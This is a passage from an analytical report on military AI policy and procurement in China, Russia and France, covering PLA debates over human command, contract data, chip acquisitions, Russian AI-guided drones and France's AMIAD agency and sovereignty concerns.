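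The newspaper article also warns that officers may miss an AI system's error, or be unable to say who was responsible for it, because even developers cannot fully explain how some systems reach their conclusions. An enemy could corrupt the training data, and a fault in one part of a highly connected system could spread to the rest. The article calls for systems to pass stability tests before entering service, and to hand a decision to a person whenever the software has low confidence in its answer. This is more cautious than Hegseth's memo, but the article is not an order, and it is unclear how thoroughly the PLA tests its systems.

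### May AI replace commanders?

Chinese military writers disagree about how much of a commander's job AI should take over. Zhu wants to automate decisions, and Hu and Sun imagine machines one day running whole operations. *PLA Daily*, however, has consistently argued that AI may sort information and draft options but a human commander must make the final decision.

In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) measured how often the newspaper repeats this. He searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of Chinese keywords on AI, command and party control. The number of articles explicitly saying that human commanders have the final say rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Keyword counts can miss irony or context, and Lim points out that readers cannot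 learn what officers privately believe from an official newspaper. His figures do show that the PLA's leadership has kept authorising the same message as its interest in AI has grown.

PLA Daily usually gives the professional reason that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Some of its writers still expect technology to override commanders' preferences. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), a 24 October article on trends in military AI, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

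The party has its own reasons to care whether people or software make military decisions. The PLA is the party's army, and at the July session Xi again demanded the party's "absolute leadership" over it. The party can promote a general, watch him and punish him for disloyalty, but it can't control software in these ways. On the other hand, software could make Xi less dependent on generals he does not trust.

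Xi appears to trust few of his commanders. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, and he is a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi's doubts about his commanders' competence explain both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI, because he hopes machines can make up for their shortcomings.

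Probasco and colleagues partly support this, reporting that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The PLA was interested in AI long before the 2026 purges, though, and other armed forces want the same software simply because it is fast. Lim's argument may explain why Xi can tolerate so many empty posts, but the PLA would probably be buying these systems anyway.

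The two positions are also closer than they look. In the November article, people move from approving each action ("in the loop") to supervising ("on the loop"), and may eventually leave the loop altogether, but the article still calls the human the "final arbiter". Commanders would write the rules in advance, and many "micro decision centres" would act on them without seeking further approval. By that definition, the PLA could keep its promise of human authority while letting machines make most decisions during a battle.

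### Military-civil fusion in the procurement records

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's arms factories to make civilian goods as well. Military-civil fusion mainly does the reverse, opening military work to civilian companies and universities. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence policy. Officials now use the term less in public, but the aims appear unchanged.

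The best evidence of how this works for AI comes from PLA notices inviting bids or announcing winners. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and sort the notices, and checked a sample by hand. "AI-related" is a broad category here, ranging from language models and drones to logistics systems and virtual reality.

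1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and a closer analysis covered the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010. The 243 companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but state-owned companies received most of the money.

| Supplier | Value of contracts | Average contract | Share of recorded bids that won |
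|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,000 | 63% |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,000 | 61% |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,000 | 61% |

The similar success rates suggest that newcomers can compete with established arms makers, at least for these contracts. The evidence is incomplete, because each notice names only the top three bidders and about a quarter give no price. Some of the "non-state" companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether fusion policy caused the pattern, since young technology companies might have sought military customers without it.

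Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public contracts for military AI in 2023 and 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons at sea. Others were for tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

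Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, using a language model to translate them and reading a large subset themselves. Many requests were for software that combines data from different sensors to find and track targets. The researchers noticed that the PLA was particularly interested in detecting ships and submarines, which would matter in a war over Taiwan, and in countering American satellites. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

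The PLA also wanted tools for cognitive operations. One proposed system would collect video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages, and use them to swap faces and generate false scenes. Another would simulate how information spreads through online social networks and changes public opinion. The PLA requested software to detect deepfakes too, so some of this work is defensive.

These documents are a weaker signal than contracts, because a request shows only what some unit wanted. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, and none was for a major weapon system. They have disappeared from the internet, and the researchers withhold the individual references, so readers cannot easily check how the researchers interpreted them. Still, the PLA wrote them to attract suppliers and had little reason to invent needs, so they are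 better evidence of its interests than a parade or a speech.

The contract notices that state a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. China's most sensitive contracts are secret, so this total is not comparable with the $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's agreements with four AI developers. The trend may be more reliable than the total. The number of notices issued between May and December, the months with complete records for both years, rose by about 20 per cent from 2023 to 2024, and their stated value rose by 12.5 per cent.

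### DeepSeek models and Nvidia chips

The PLA can also use civilian AI without commissioning it. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, publishes the weights of its language models, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run the models. A military laboratory can download the weights, run the models on its own computers and train them further. Anthropic could try to set terms for the Pentagon because it controls access to its models, but a company that has published its weights has mostly given up that power.

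The best-known military example is Norinco's DeepSeek-powered combat vehicle. Norinco sells vehicles, so its display of this one is weak evidence that the PLA uses the model in the field. However, Probasco and colleagues found signs that the PLA is building on Chinese language models trained with American chips, which would give it some benefit from those chips even where it has none itself.

It also seeks them directly. American rules restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and some Chinese universities are on a blacklist that makes a licence very unlikely. One is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA. In McFaul and colleagues' data, it won 33 AI contracts, the most in the group.

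In October 2026 the university bought two H200 chips, among the most capable made by the American company Nvidia, for 874,700 yuan, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The seller was a little-known Chinese company. The university also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power. Two of them gave its cybersecurity school seven months' access to servers with eight H200s each, to adapt and train AI models. Each contract cost about as much as one chip, so renting is much cheaper for a short project. The university also doesn't have to get rented hardware through customs.

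Other universities have done the same. Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese records and found several institutions with close links to the defence industry or military research. A CNN investigation, quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Sizov notes that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces had tried to get advanced Nvidia chips.

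The records show that Chinese institutions with military ties still want American chips and can get some, but not that China has a large military computing programme. Two chips or a few rented servers are enough to adapt an existing model or run simulations, but companies use many thousands of chips to train a frontier model. The purpose of the chips is also often unclear. Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s were for its management school, while another of its institutes rented older Nvidia chips to simulate structures and fluid flow, which could be for aircraft or something entirely civilian.

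The PLA may be moving to Chinese hardware. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, studied several hundred PLA tenders over six months of 2025 and found that more contractors were claiming to use only domestic equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips. BusinessWorld reported that Reuters could not confirm this trend, but that Reuters' own search of tenders and patents found PLA-linked institutions requesting and using Huawei chips.

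### Internal security and surveillance

The PLA mainly prepares for war with other countries, but it also helps the party keep control at home, and the same AI can serve both purposes. Its requests included systems that recognise people by their face or walk, and tools for recovering deleted data. Some were for Tibet and Xinjiang, where the government has long feared unrest. One was for portable deepfake equipment for Tibet. Another combined such equipment with translating loudspeakers and drones that address crowds. Probasco and colleagues think the Tibetan system could be used to manipulate public opinion, though the request does not show that anyone has used it that way.

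Suppliers of surveillance and military AI also overlap. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, helped build China's first mass system for recognising voices and monitoring calls, and played a key part in surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. A closely connected company, iFlytek Digital, won 20 AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, more than any other company without declared state ownership. These included contracts for a translation system and decision-support software. Domestic surveillance work has probably made such companies more useful to the armed forces, since both surveillance and military work require identifying people and extracting meaning from huge amounts of sound and video.

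### Money and combat experience

China publishes no budget for military AI, and outside estimates rely on the small part of its spending that is public. In *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of procurement in 2020, CSET found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 public records. It concluded that AI was a small fraction of the PLA's purchases, but that the PLA spent roughly as much on it as the American military did. That estimate predates today's language models and the very large American budget requests for drones, so it is weak evidence of how the two countries' spending compares in 2026.

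There is more evidence of what equipment China has than of how well it works. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly with piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade cannot show whether a drone would find its target while an enemy was jamming its radio and sensors.

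The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it lacks the combat data that Zhu wants to collect, and its commanders have never had to rely on these systems in battle. It can still run exercises and study other countries' wars, and one of its requests was for software to translate Ukrainian documents. Xi's demands in July for realistic testing, and for closer supervision of major projects to prevent corruption, suggest that he too has doubts about what the PLA has bought.

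## What has Russia said and done?

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin told students that AI was the future of all humankind and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He was speaking in the Yaroslavl region at an "open lesson" on choosing a career, which the Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online. His opening speech, in Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), was about competing with larger and more technically advanced countries. In it, he listed space, energy, transport and biology among the promising fields, but not AI.

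Putin's other remarks about AI were less aggressive. AAP's *Putin* (2017) reported that he thought it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and that he promised to share Russian know-how with other countries. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender, but he announced no programme or funding.

Journalists and scholars soon quoted Putin's sentence about ruling the world as a sign of a race. WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017) opened with it that same month. In 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* credited Putin with bringing AI from the laboratories to the forefront of international politics. Julian Nocetti, whom Puranen and Kukkola cite, argues that Putin was responding to the AI plan China had published that summer. The remark may therefore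 show that Putin was worried about other countries' plans, but it is very weak evidence of what Russia was doing.

Putin returned to it on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, a Moscow conference organised by the Russian bank Sber. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*, he said that things had changed radically since then and that having the most advanced AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority. This view suits him, because Russia has fallen behind. He now seemed more worried about dependence on foreign technology. According to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026), he said Russia must avoid a situation in which someone abroad presses a button "and everything stops working", or secretly uses the software for their own purposes. He reminded the audience that foreign partners had "simply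 left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position.

### Strategies and new organisations

Putin approved a national AI strategy in October 2019. His decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), also required yearly progress reports and funding for the strategy in every federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The funding made the decree a more expensive signal than the 2017 remark, though the decree did not specify how much of the money was for defence.

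The government revised the strategy in February 2024. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, notes that it names the United States and China as the leading AI powers and does not present Russia as their rival in frontier research. Instead, Russia would apply existing methods in industry, government and defence. The strategy targets one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) of computing power by 2030, up from 0.073. It also calls for 15,500 new AI graduates a year, about five times as many as in 2022. At the November conference Putin proposed another update, covering the years to 2036, according to Izvestia's *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта»* (2026).

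Russia developed military plans for AI alongside its civilian ones. Puranen and Kukkola report that in 2020 Putin called AI a military priority, needed to counter American and NATO advantages. The defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces in 2022. By then officials had also made AI a priority of the next state armament programme, the plan for developing and buying weapons, which is due to start in 2027. In June 2025 Putin ordered that this programme focus on advanced technology, particularly AI, and include land and sea robots. Because the programme is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much money the government committed after his order, or whether it cut spending on tanks and missiles to fund AI.

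In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI, whose tasks include building Russian language models and securing the chips and electricity to run them. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex. A draft AI law published the following month would tighten state control over civilian systems but exempt defence and security.

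The biggest change to the armed forces has been a new branch for drones. It grew partly out of volunteer groups such as Project Archangel, which an entrepreneur founded in 2022 and which has trained thousands of people at centres in about 20 cities. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up its own centre, Rubicon, which absorbed some of the best volunteer units. Rubicon's operators fight and also travel along the front to teach others. In 2025 the ministry created the Unmanned Systems Forces, with Rubicon as their leading formation. Russia had a separate organisation for drones well before Hegseth announced the American one. But people still control most Russian drones, so the new branch is stronger evidence of Russia's commitment to drones than to AI.

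On 23 June 2026, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told graduates of military and security academies that the armed forces were "actively introducing elements of artificial intelligence", and that it was the graduates' job to improve the tactics for using them, according to Vesti's *ВС РФ активно внедряют технику с ИИ*. Six days later he told military reporters that AI was one of the ministry's priority projects. He said that drones used it to recognise images, lock on to targets and navigate, and that the ministry was filling a data centre with information for all its unmanned systems (Sputnik, *俄国防部长：将人工智能引入军队是俄罗斯国防部的优先事项之一*, 2026). He gave no numbers, but each use of AI he described matches something outside analysts have found in Russian equipment or software.

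### From one grand system to many small tools

For two decades the Russian military wanted a single automated network linking every sensor, commander and weapon. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, also by Bondar, describes how the defence ministry began by writing technical standards in the early 2000s. In 2013 it replaced Microsoft Windows with a Russian operating system, Astra Linux. The ministry never got the network it wanted. It relied on Soviet-era institutes that were good at missiles but bad at software, and they still collected users' requirements partly through paper questionnaires. A version for front-line units went into production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and it coped poorly with jamming.

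When the full-scale war with Ukraine began in 2022, Russian soldiers improvised with civilian apps. They planned routes and marked targets in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Both apps proved risky. Russia banned Discord in 2024, though many units kept using it through VPNs. In early 2025, a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware spread among the troops and sent out their locations, contacts and files.

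Volunteers and civilian engineers began writing replacements, and the armed forces took up the ones that worked. The best documented is a set of three programs called Glaz, Groza and ZOV Maps. Their developer is unknown. Units probably started testing Glaz and Groza in early 2024, and by August 2025 the programs were in fairly wide use. In an artillery strike they work as follows:

1. A drone operator sees a target, places a crosshair on it and clicks. Glaz, which runs on the drone's remote controller, works out the target's coordinates from the drone's flight data.
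2. The coordinates appear on a tablet or laptop running Groza. It looks up the firing tables for the gun or mortar and calculates the range, direction and elevation.
3. An officer sends these figures to the gun crew, which fires.
4. The operator moves the crosshair to where the shell landed, and Groza calculates a correction.

ZOV Maps supplies the maps, which also work offline. Newer versions of Groza can plan drone routes and reserve radio frequencies, so that Russian units jam each other less often. CSIS reports that the software has cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

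None of the four steps above requires machine learning, although Grantland and colleagues include all three programs among the products of an "AI-driven arms race". Ordinary software can calculate coordinates and look up firing tables, and a person picks the target. The programs are good evidence that Russia has learned to use software in war, but weaker evidence that it uses AI.

The defence ministry is still pursuing larger systems. In August 2025 Belousov announced Svod, which is meant to combine reports from drones, other sensors and troops into one picture for commanders. CSIS could not establish whether it was new or a reworked earlier project. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* notes that Russia is "not a pioneer" in this area and that several other armed forces have more sophisticated systems.

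### Turning drone video into training data

AI matters more in how Russia uses the video afterwards. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a single database of the losses that Russian drones inflict. That August, staff at one army headquarters showed him software that automatically collects and analyses operators' reports. Each pilot has a personal number linked to their footage, which makes it harder to exaggerate results and lets instructors see whether someone is improving. The footage is also used to train AI.

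CSIS calls the ministry's video of the visit probable propaganda. The plan still makes sense, because Russia has a huge supply of recent combat data, which China's armed forces lack and want. A deputy head of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, said that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day. Footage on that scale could help developers train image-recognition models on real vehicles seen through smoke, snow and camouflage. Nobody outside Russia has shown how much the models have improved as a result.

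Russian military researchers judge their own AI to be much better with images and sound than with text. On the usual nine-point scale of technical readiness, they rate visual and audio analysis at six to nine, which ranges from a tested prototype to proven equipment, and text analysis at one to three, which means early research. The weakness in text is a handicap for headquarters, where paperwork takes up more than half of commanders' time for planning and running operations. The Pentagon has given chatbots to millions of staff, but the Russian armed forces had no certified text tool for secure use when CSIS published its study.

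In Russian plans for command systems, AI forecasts losses and the speed of an advance and suggests courses of action, but the commander decides. *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* also finds that Russian military thinking keeps humans firmly in the loop for now. At least one Russian drone may already operate with less human control.

### Drones that carry AI

The table compares the main drones that Bondar and the makers describe as using AI.

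| Drone | What the AI is supposed to do | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone | Combine sensor data and help the operator | Mostly the maker's claims; Ukrainian specialists found no advanced computer on board |
| Lancet, an exploding drone | Recognise targets and guide the final approach | Claims by the maker and one operator; Ukrainian specialists think a person steered one publicised strike |
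| Molniya, a cheap exploding drone | Keep following a chosen target if the radio link fails | Fairly good; the function is standard on mass-produced versions |
| Geran, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed | Recognise targets and navigate, in some versions | Ukraine recovered an Nvidia AI computer from one Shahed-type drone |
| V2U, an exploding drone | Find, choose and attack targets alone | Recovered drones had no link to an operator |

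Of these, Molniya is probably the best example of how Russia uses AI. Volunteers designed it in garages, using foam, plywood and civilian electronics, and the state then paid for mass production. An operator picks the target, and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. The software can't tell a tank from a tractor, but it can finish an attack when Ukrainian jamming cuts the radio link. Early Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, and versions with better cameras and satellite links about $5,000, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

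The V2U drone may be a fully autonomous weapon. Those that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, so an operator could have controlled them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other outside link, so they had to either pick their own targets or fly to a place that someone chose before launch. V2Us also carry an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software in flight. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

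Some of Bondar's other evidence is less convincing. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. She thinks the drones made this decision themselves, as a group. But V2Us still had modems a month later, so people may have been directing the seven drones. She also infers that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says she cannot confirm this.

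### Chips, people and money

Western sanctions, which began after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and became much stricter in 2022, have not kept foreign electronics out of Russian drones. Bondar searched a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts recovered from Russian weapons and found 705 that could support AI in drones, though many of the processors may have had nothing to do with AI. American companies designed or sold about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies designed or sold less than 9 per cent of the total, but China and Hong Kong have become the main route by which Western parts reach Russia. Most of the parts are ordinary commercial products, which are hard to control.

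Sanctions probably hamper the training of large models more, because it requires data centres full of advanced chips. The war has also driven engineers abroad and foreign technology companies out of the country. Russia's civilian AI industry was already small. In 2022 its market for AI services was worth about 12 billion roubles, or $150 million, which is less than the $200 million ceiling on one of the Pentagon's agreements with an AI developer.

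Russian developers therefore build on models whose weights foreign companies have published, including Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Russia also has its own models, such as GigaChat and YandexGPT. In November 2025 Putin insisted that defence and security services use only Russian AI, which is hard to reconcile with building on foreign models. Running a downloaded model on Russian computers addresses his worry that someone abroad could switch it off, but not his worry that a model carries the values of the people who trained it.

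Cooperation with other countries helps fill some of the gaps. Iran supplied the Shahed design and the expertise to build it in Russia. Huawei has worked with Russian universities and companies, and in February 2024 Russian and Chinese officials said they had discussed the military use of AI. Bondar thinks the partnership with China has limits, because China is the much stronger partner and has called for restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few restrictions as possible.

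Russia's best-known admission of weakness is an estimate that it is one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in systems for managing drones. Ukraine's Delta, for example, gives units a shared picture of the battlefield. Grantland and colleagues attribute the estimate to Russian officials, but according to CSIS it came from Russian military scholars in early 2025. The estimate does not cover AI in general, and it predates Svod and the new database.

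### How much of it is publicity?

Russian claims about AI deserve little trust without wreckage, footage or reports from the other side. In 2021, for example, Kronshtadt, the company that makes Orion, presented plans for an uncrewed jet called Grom that would command a swarm of ten small drones. In 2023 it needed a partner to develop the swarm software, and in 2024 it was still showing only a new version of the airframe. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Bondar found no sign that Russian forces had ever used such a swarm, although they often try out unfinished equipment in combat.

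On the other side, C2COE, a NATO centre that studies military command, urges NATO's land forces to prepare for Russian advantages "accelerated by digitalization and AI". The centre and Project Ploughshares both cite Bondar's work, so neither is fully independent of it. Much of her evidence comes from Ukraine, which has reasons to stress both the Russian threat and the Western parts inside Russian drones. But anyone who recovers a V2U can check whether it has a modem, and Molniya is too common at the front for its guidance to be only a publicity claim.

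War has made Russia a serious user of a few narrow kinds of AI, mainly software that helps a drone see and steer when its radio fails. There is much less evidence for claims about swarms, automated headquarters or a lead over other countries. Section 7 covers the measured effects of AI guidance on the fighting.

### Information and cyber operations

Before 2022, some Russian military writers expected information operations to decide future wars. Puranen and Kukkola describe arguments that manipulation and deception could have effects comparable to those of conventional or even nuclear weapons. The invasion of Ukraine turned attention back to large battles, but Grantland and colleagues report that Russia has used deepfakes and AI-generated propaganda to influence views of the war. Putin fears the same kind of influence at home. In November 2026 he said that a model trained on foreign values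 "imperceptibly suggests" them to millions of people, and he asked Russian cultural and scientific institutions to digitise more material for training. Much less is publicly known about AI in Russian hacking. The spyware in AlpineQuest shows that Russia's own forces are also vulnerable to hacking, though such an attack doesn't require AI.

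## What has France said and done?

French planning for military AI dates from 2018, when Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote a report on national AI policy for the government. He named defence as a priority sector, alongside health, transport and the environment. In 2019 Florence Parly, the minister of the armed forces, presented a military AI strategy and called AI an "essential" investment. According to Grantland and colleagues, her ministry's AI task force argued that without AI, France would miss a major technological turning point and lose its operational edge. The ministry also expected AI to help it protect its troops and comply with the laws of war. It argued for AI as a way to keep up, whereas China's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world.

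France took another five years to set up a central organisation for this work. Meanwhile, the armed forces and the ministry's offices started many projects of their own. *L'IA enjeux de défense*, the Ministère des Armées' press kit for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, put the number of uses at more than 400, from ideas to systems already in service.

### AMIAD and its supercomputer

In May 2024 the ministry created a defence AI agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), which answers to the minister. Two months later, in a presentation to researchers, *Journée IA et Défense* (2024), the agency summed up its mission as putting AI "into production", which means turning experiments into tools that soldiers and staff use every day.

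AMIAD started with about 50 experts from existing teams in the ministry, had 105 staff by January 2025 and planned to have about 300 by 2026. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told members of parliament that the agency was reinventing how the ministry works and had to accept the risk of mistakes, according to Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025). ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* gives the agency's budget as €300 million, though it is unclear whether this is per year. If it is, the agency would spend €2.1 billion from 2024 to 2030, about as much as the ministry's whole plan for defence AI.

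The agency's technical branch is at Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany. Its research branch is at Palaiseau, outside Paris, on the campus of the École polytechnique, an engineering school under the ministry's authority. The ministry has planned 15 smaller centres for data and AI, close to the units that will use them.

The agency's biggest known purchase is a supercomputer called Asgard. The Ministère des Armées said it would be Europe's most powerful *classified* supercomputer dedicated to AI, a narrower claim than that of Grantland and colleagues, who call it the most powerful supercomputer in Europe. The ministry wanted to use it to train models and adapt them to military tasks, which may involve data too secret for a commercial cloud. It ordered the machine from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange, and expected it to be fully operational by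 the end of 2025.

Most of AMIAD's other known projects are still research:

- The agency has worked on adding AI to jamming equipment.
- It signed an agreement with the aircraft maker Dassault to study AI for air combat, including autonomy, as Theatrum Belli's *Collaboration entre Dassault Aviation et l’Agence ministérielle pour l’IA de Défense (AMIAD)* reports.
- In February 2026 it founded a joint laboratory for robots and drones with ENSTA, another engineering school.
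- Pendragon is a project for a military unit of robots. France distinguishes between partly and fully autonomous weapons, a line that section 11 explains.

Such agreements cost little and leave the ministry free to stop later. Asgard is a stronger signal, because the ministry has to pay for the machine whether or not the research succeeds.

### Agreements with Mistral and Airbus

On 8 January 2026 the ministry announced a three-year framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French company that builds language models. The agreement gives the armed forces, and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, access to Mistral's models, software and services. The models will run on France's own infrastructure, according to *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026). AMIAD oversees the agreement.

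A framework agreement sets the terms for future orders and usually commits little money until the buyer places one, so the announcement shows whom the ministry wants to buy from but not how much it will buy. There is more evidence of how the ministry wants to use the models. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy director for technical matters, lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling the Pendragon robots. These uses range from office work to something close to combat. Controlling the robots requires far more reliability than drafting contracts, because a lawyer can correct a bad draft.

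The Airbus contract described in section 1 is with the DGA, France's arms procurement agency, and dates from December 2025. It is worth up to €50 million, a figure Grantland and colleagues took from Airbus's announcement. They report that AI integration is starting in areas such as maritime surveillance, with a system called Spationav, and will then expand to intelligence, cyber operations and networks.

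France has also had trouble buying AI quickly. On 19 June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, declared defence AI an "essential security interest". EU law normally requires governments to open public contracts to competition but allows exceptions for such interests. Vautrin said the decision put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography, and would let the ministry complete some purchases in weeks instead of months. The Ministère des Armées' announcement, *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow "the use or suppression of force". That seems to exclude a chatbot for paperwork, although Vautrin also expected benefits for cybersecurity and intelligence.

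Buying software quickly is of little use if it doesn't work with existing equipment. The DGA is therefore rewriting its standard contract clauses to make manufacturers accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD in their systems, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Hegseth also wants to buy faster, but he concentrated on removing internal rules, while the French ministry is adding requirements for suppliers.

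### Is the €2 billion in the budget?

The official record of Rondepierre's hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, supports the government's spending figure for defence AI. It refers to a ministerial plan to spend "more than" €2 billion by 2030 on several large projects, including Asgard.

The latest military spending law, *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (Assemblée nationale et Sénat, 2026), raises planned defence spending by €36 billion, to about €436 billion for 2024–2030. An annexed report sets goals for AI but gives no costs for them. If the €2 billion falls within the same seven years, it is about 0.5% of the total. The law also adds €500 million for early-stage research. The examples it gives of this research include quantum technology, naval drones and data processing for maritime patrols, but not AI as a separate field.

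The goals in the annex are easier to check than the spending. At the end of 2024 the armed forces had only basic parts of ARTEMIS.IA, their platform for processing large amounts of data with AI, and limited computing power. The goals are for them to be able to use AI on all their networks by 2030 and to have renewed Asgard by 2035. France also plans to have 50 PROTEUS systems by 2030, which are truck-mounted 20 mm guns for shooting down drones, with some AI built in. Another goal is to staff new capabilities without raising the ministry's target of 275,000 personnel, partly by using AI more widely.

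Parliament still has to approve the money each year, and France, like the United States, had trouble with its budget in 2026. In October Vautrin warned that if parliament did not adopt a 2027 budget by the end of the year, defence spending would stay at its 2026 level. According to Boursorama's *Programmes d'armement "bloqués"* (2026), that would be €6.5 billion less than planned and would hold up arms programmes. The shortfall would be more than three times the cost of the whole AI plan, though it is unclear how much of it would come out of AI spending.

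### What sovereignty means for a nuclear power

French officials justify most of these choices on grounds of sovereignty, which here means being able to use, maintain and change a system without another country's permission. In the August law, parliament called cooperation with allies, including the United States, indispensable, but said it must not make France dependent on them to use, maintain, develop or export its weapons.

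France's nuclear weapons give it a particular reason to avoid relying on American AI. It built its own nuclear force so that its president could act without American consent. That independence would be weaker if the president's information came through AI systems that an American company could switch off, even if AI had no part in the decision to launch. Staff might use such systems to analyse satellite images, plan submarine movements or protect communications.

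France's dependence on foreign technology would cause trouble faster for some imports than for others. A foreign cloud provider could cut off access at once, and might have to if its government ordered it. A model that runs on the supplier's computers carries the same risk, and the supplier could also change the model's behaviour or terms of use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier may object to military uses even in its own country. A model installed on French computers would keep working, though the ministry might lose updates. Chips would also keep working, but France could struggle to replace or add to them if the United States refused export licences.

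France has reduced some of these dependences more than others.

| Part of the chain | French or European supply | What France imports |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Mistral's models, on French infrastructure | Foreign models are an alternative, not a necessity |
| Supercomputer | Orange is one of Asgard's two suppliers | The other supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, is American |
| Data software | ARTEMIS.IA | Foreign software, which the August law aims to replace |
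| AI chips | No close rival to the leading American designs | The most advanced chips |
| Large surveillance drones | Cheaper French models in development | Nine American Reapers in service at the end of 2024 |

Under the August law, research on military AI is to use French and European technology. It is hard to see how France could apply this strictly while an American company supplies its main military AI computer. The law also defines a "sovereign" drone as one whose engine, structure, flight computers, data links and autonomy software all come from the EU or four associated countries, but the definition doesn't mention the chips inside the flight computers. France seems to be trying to choose its dependencies, since it cannot avoid them all. The ministry came close to admitting this in its June statement, when it said it must control the dependencies "to which it consents".

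### Can a medium-sized budget keep up?

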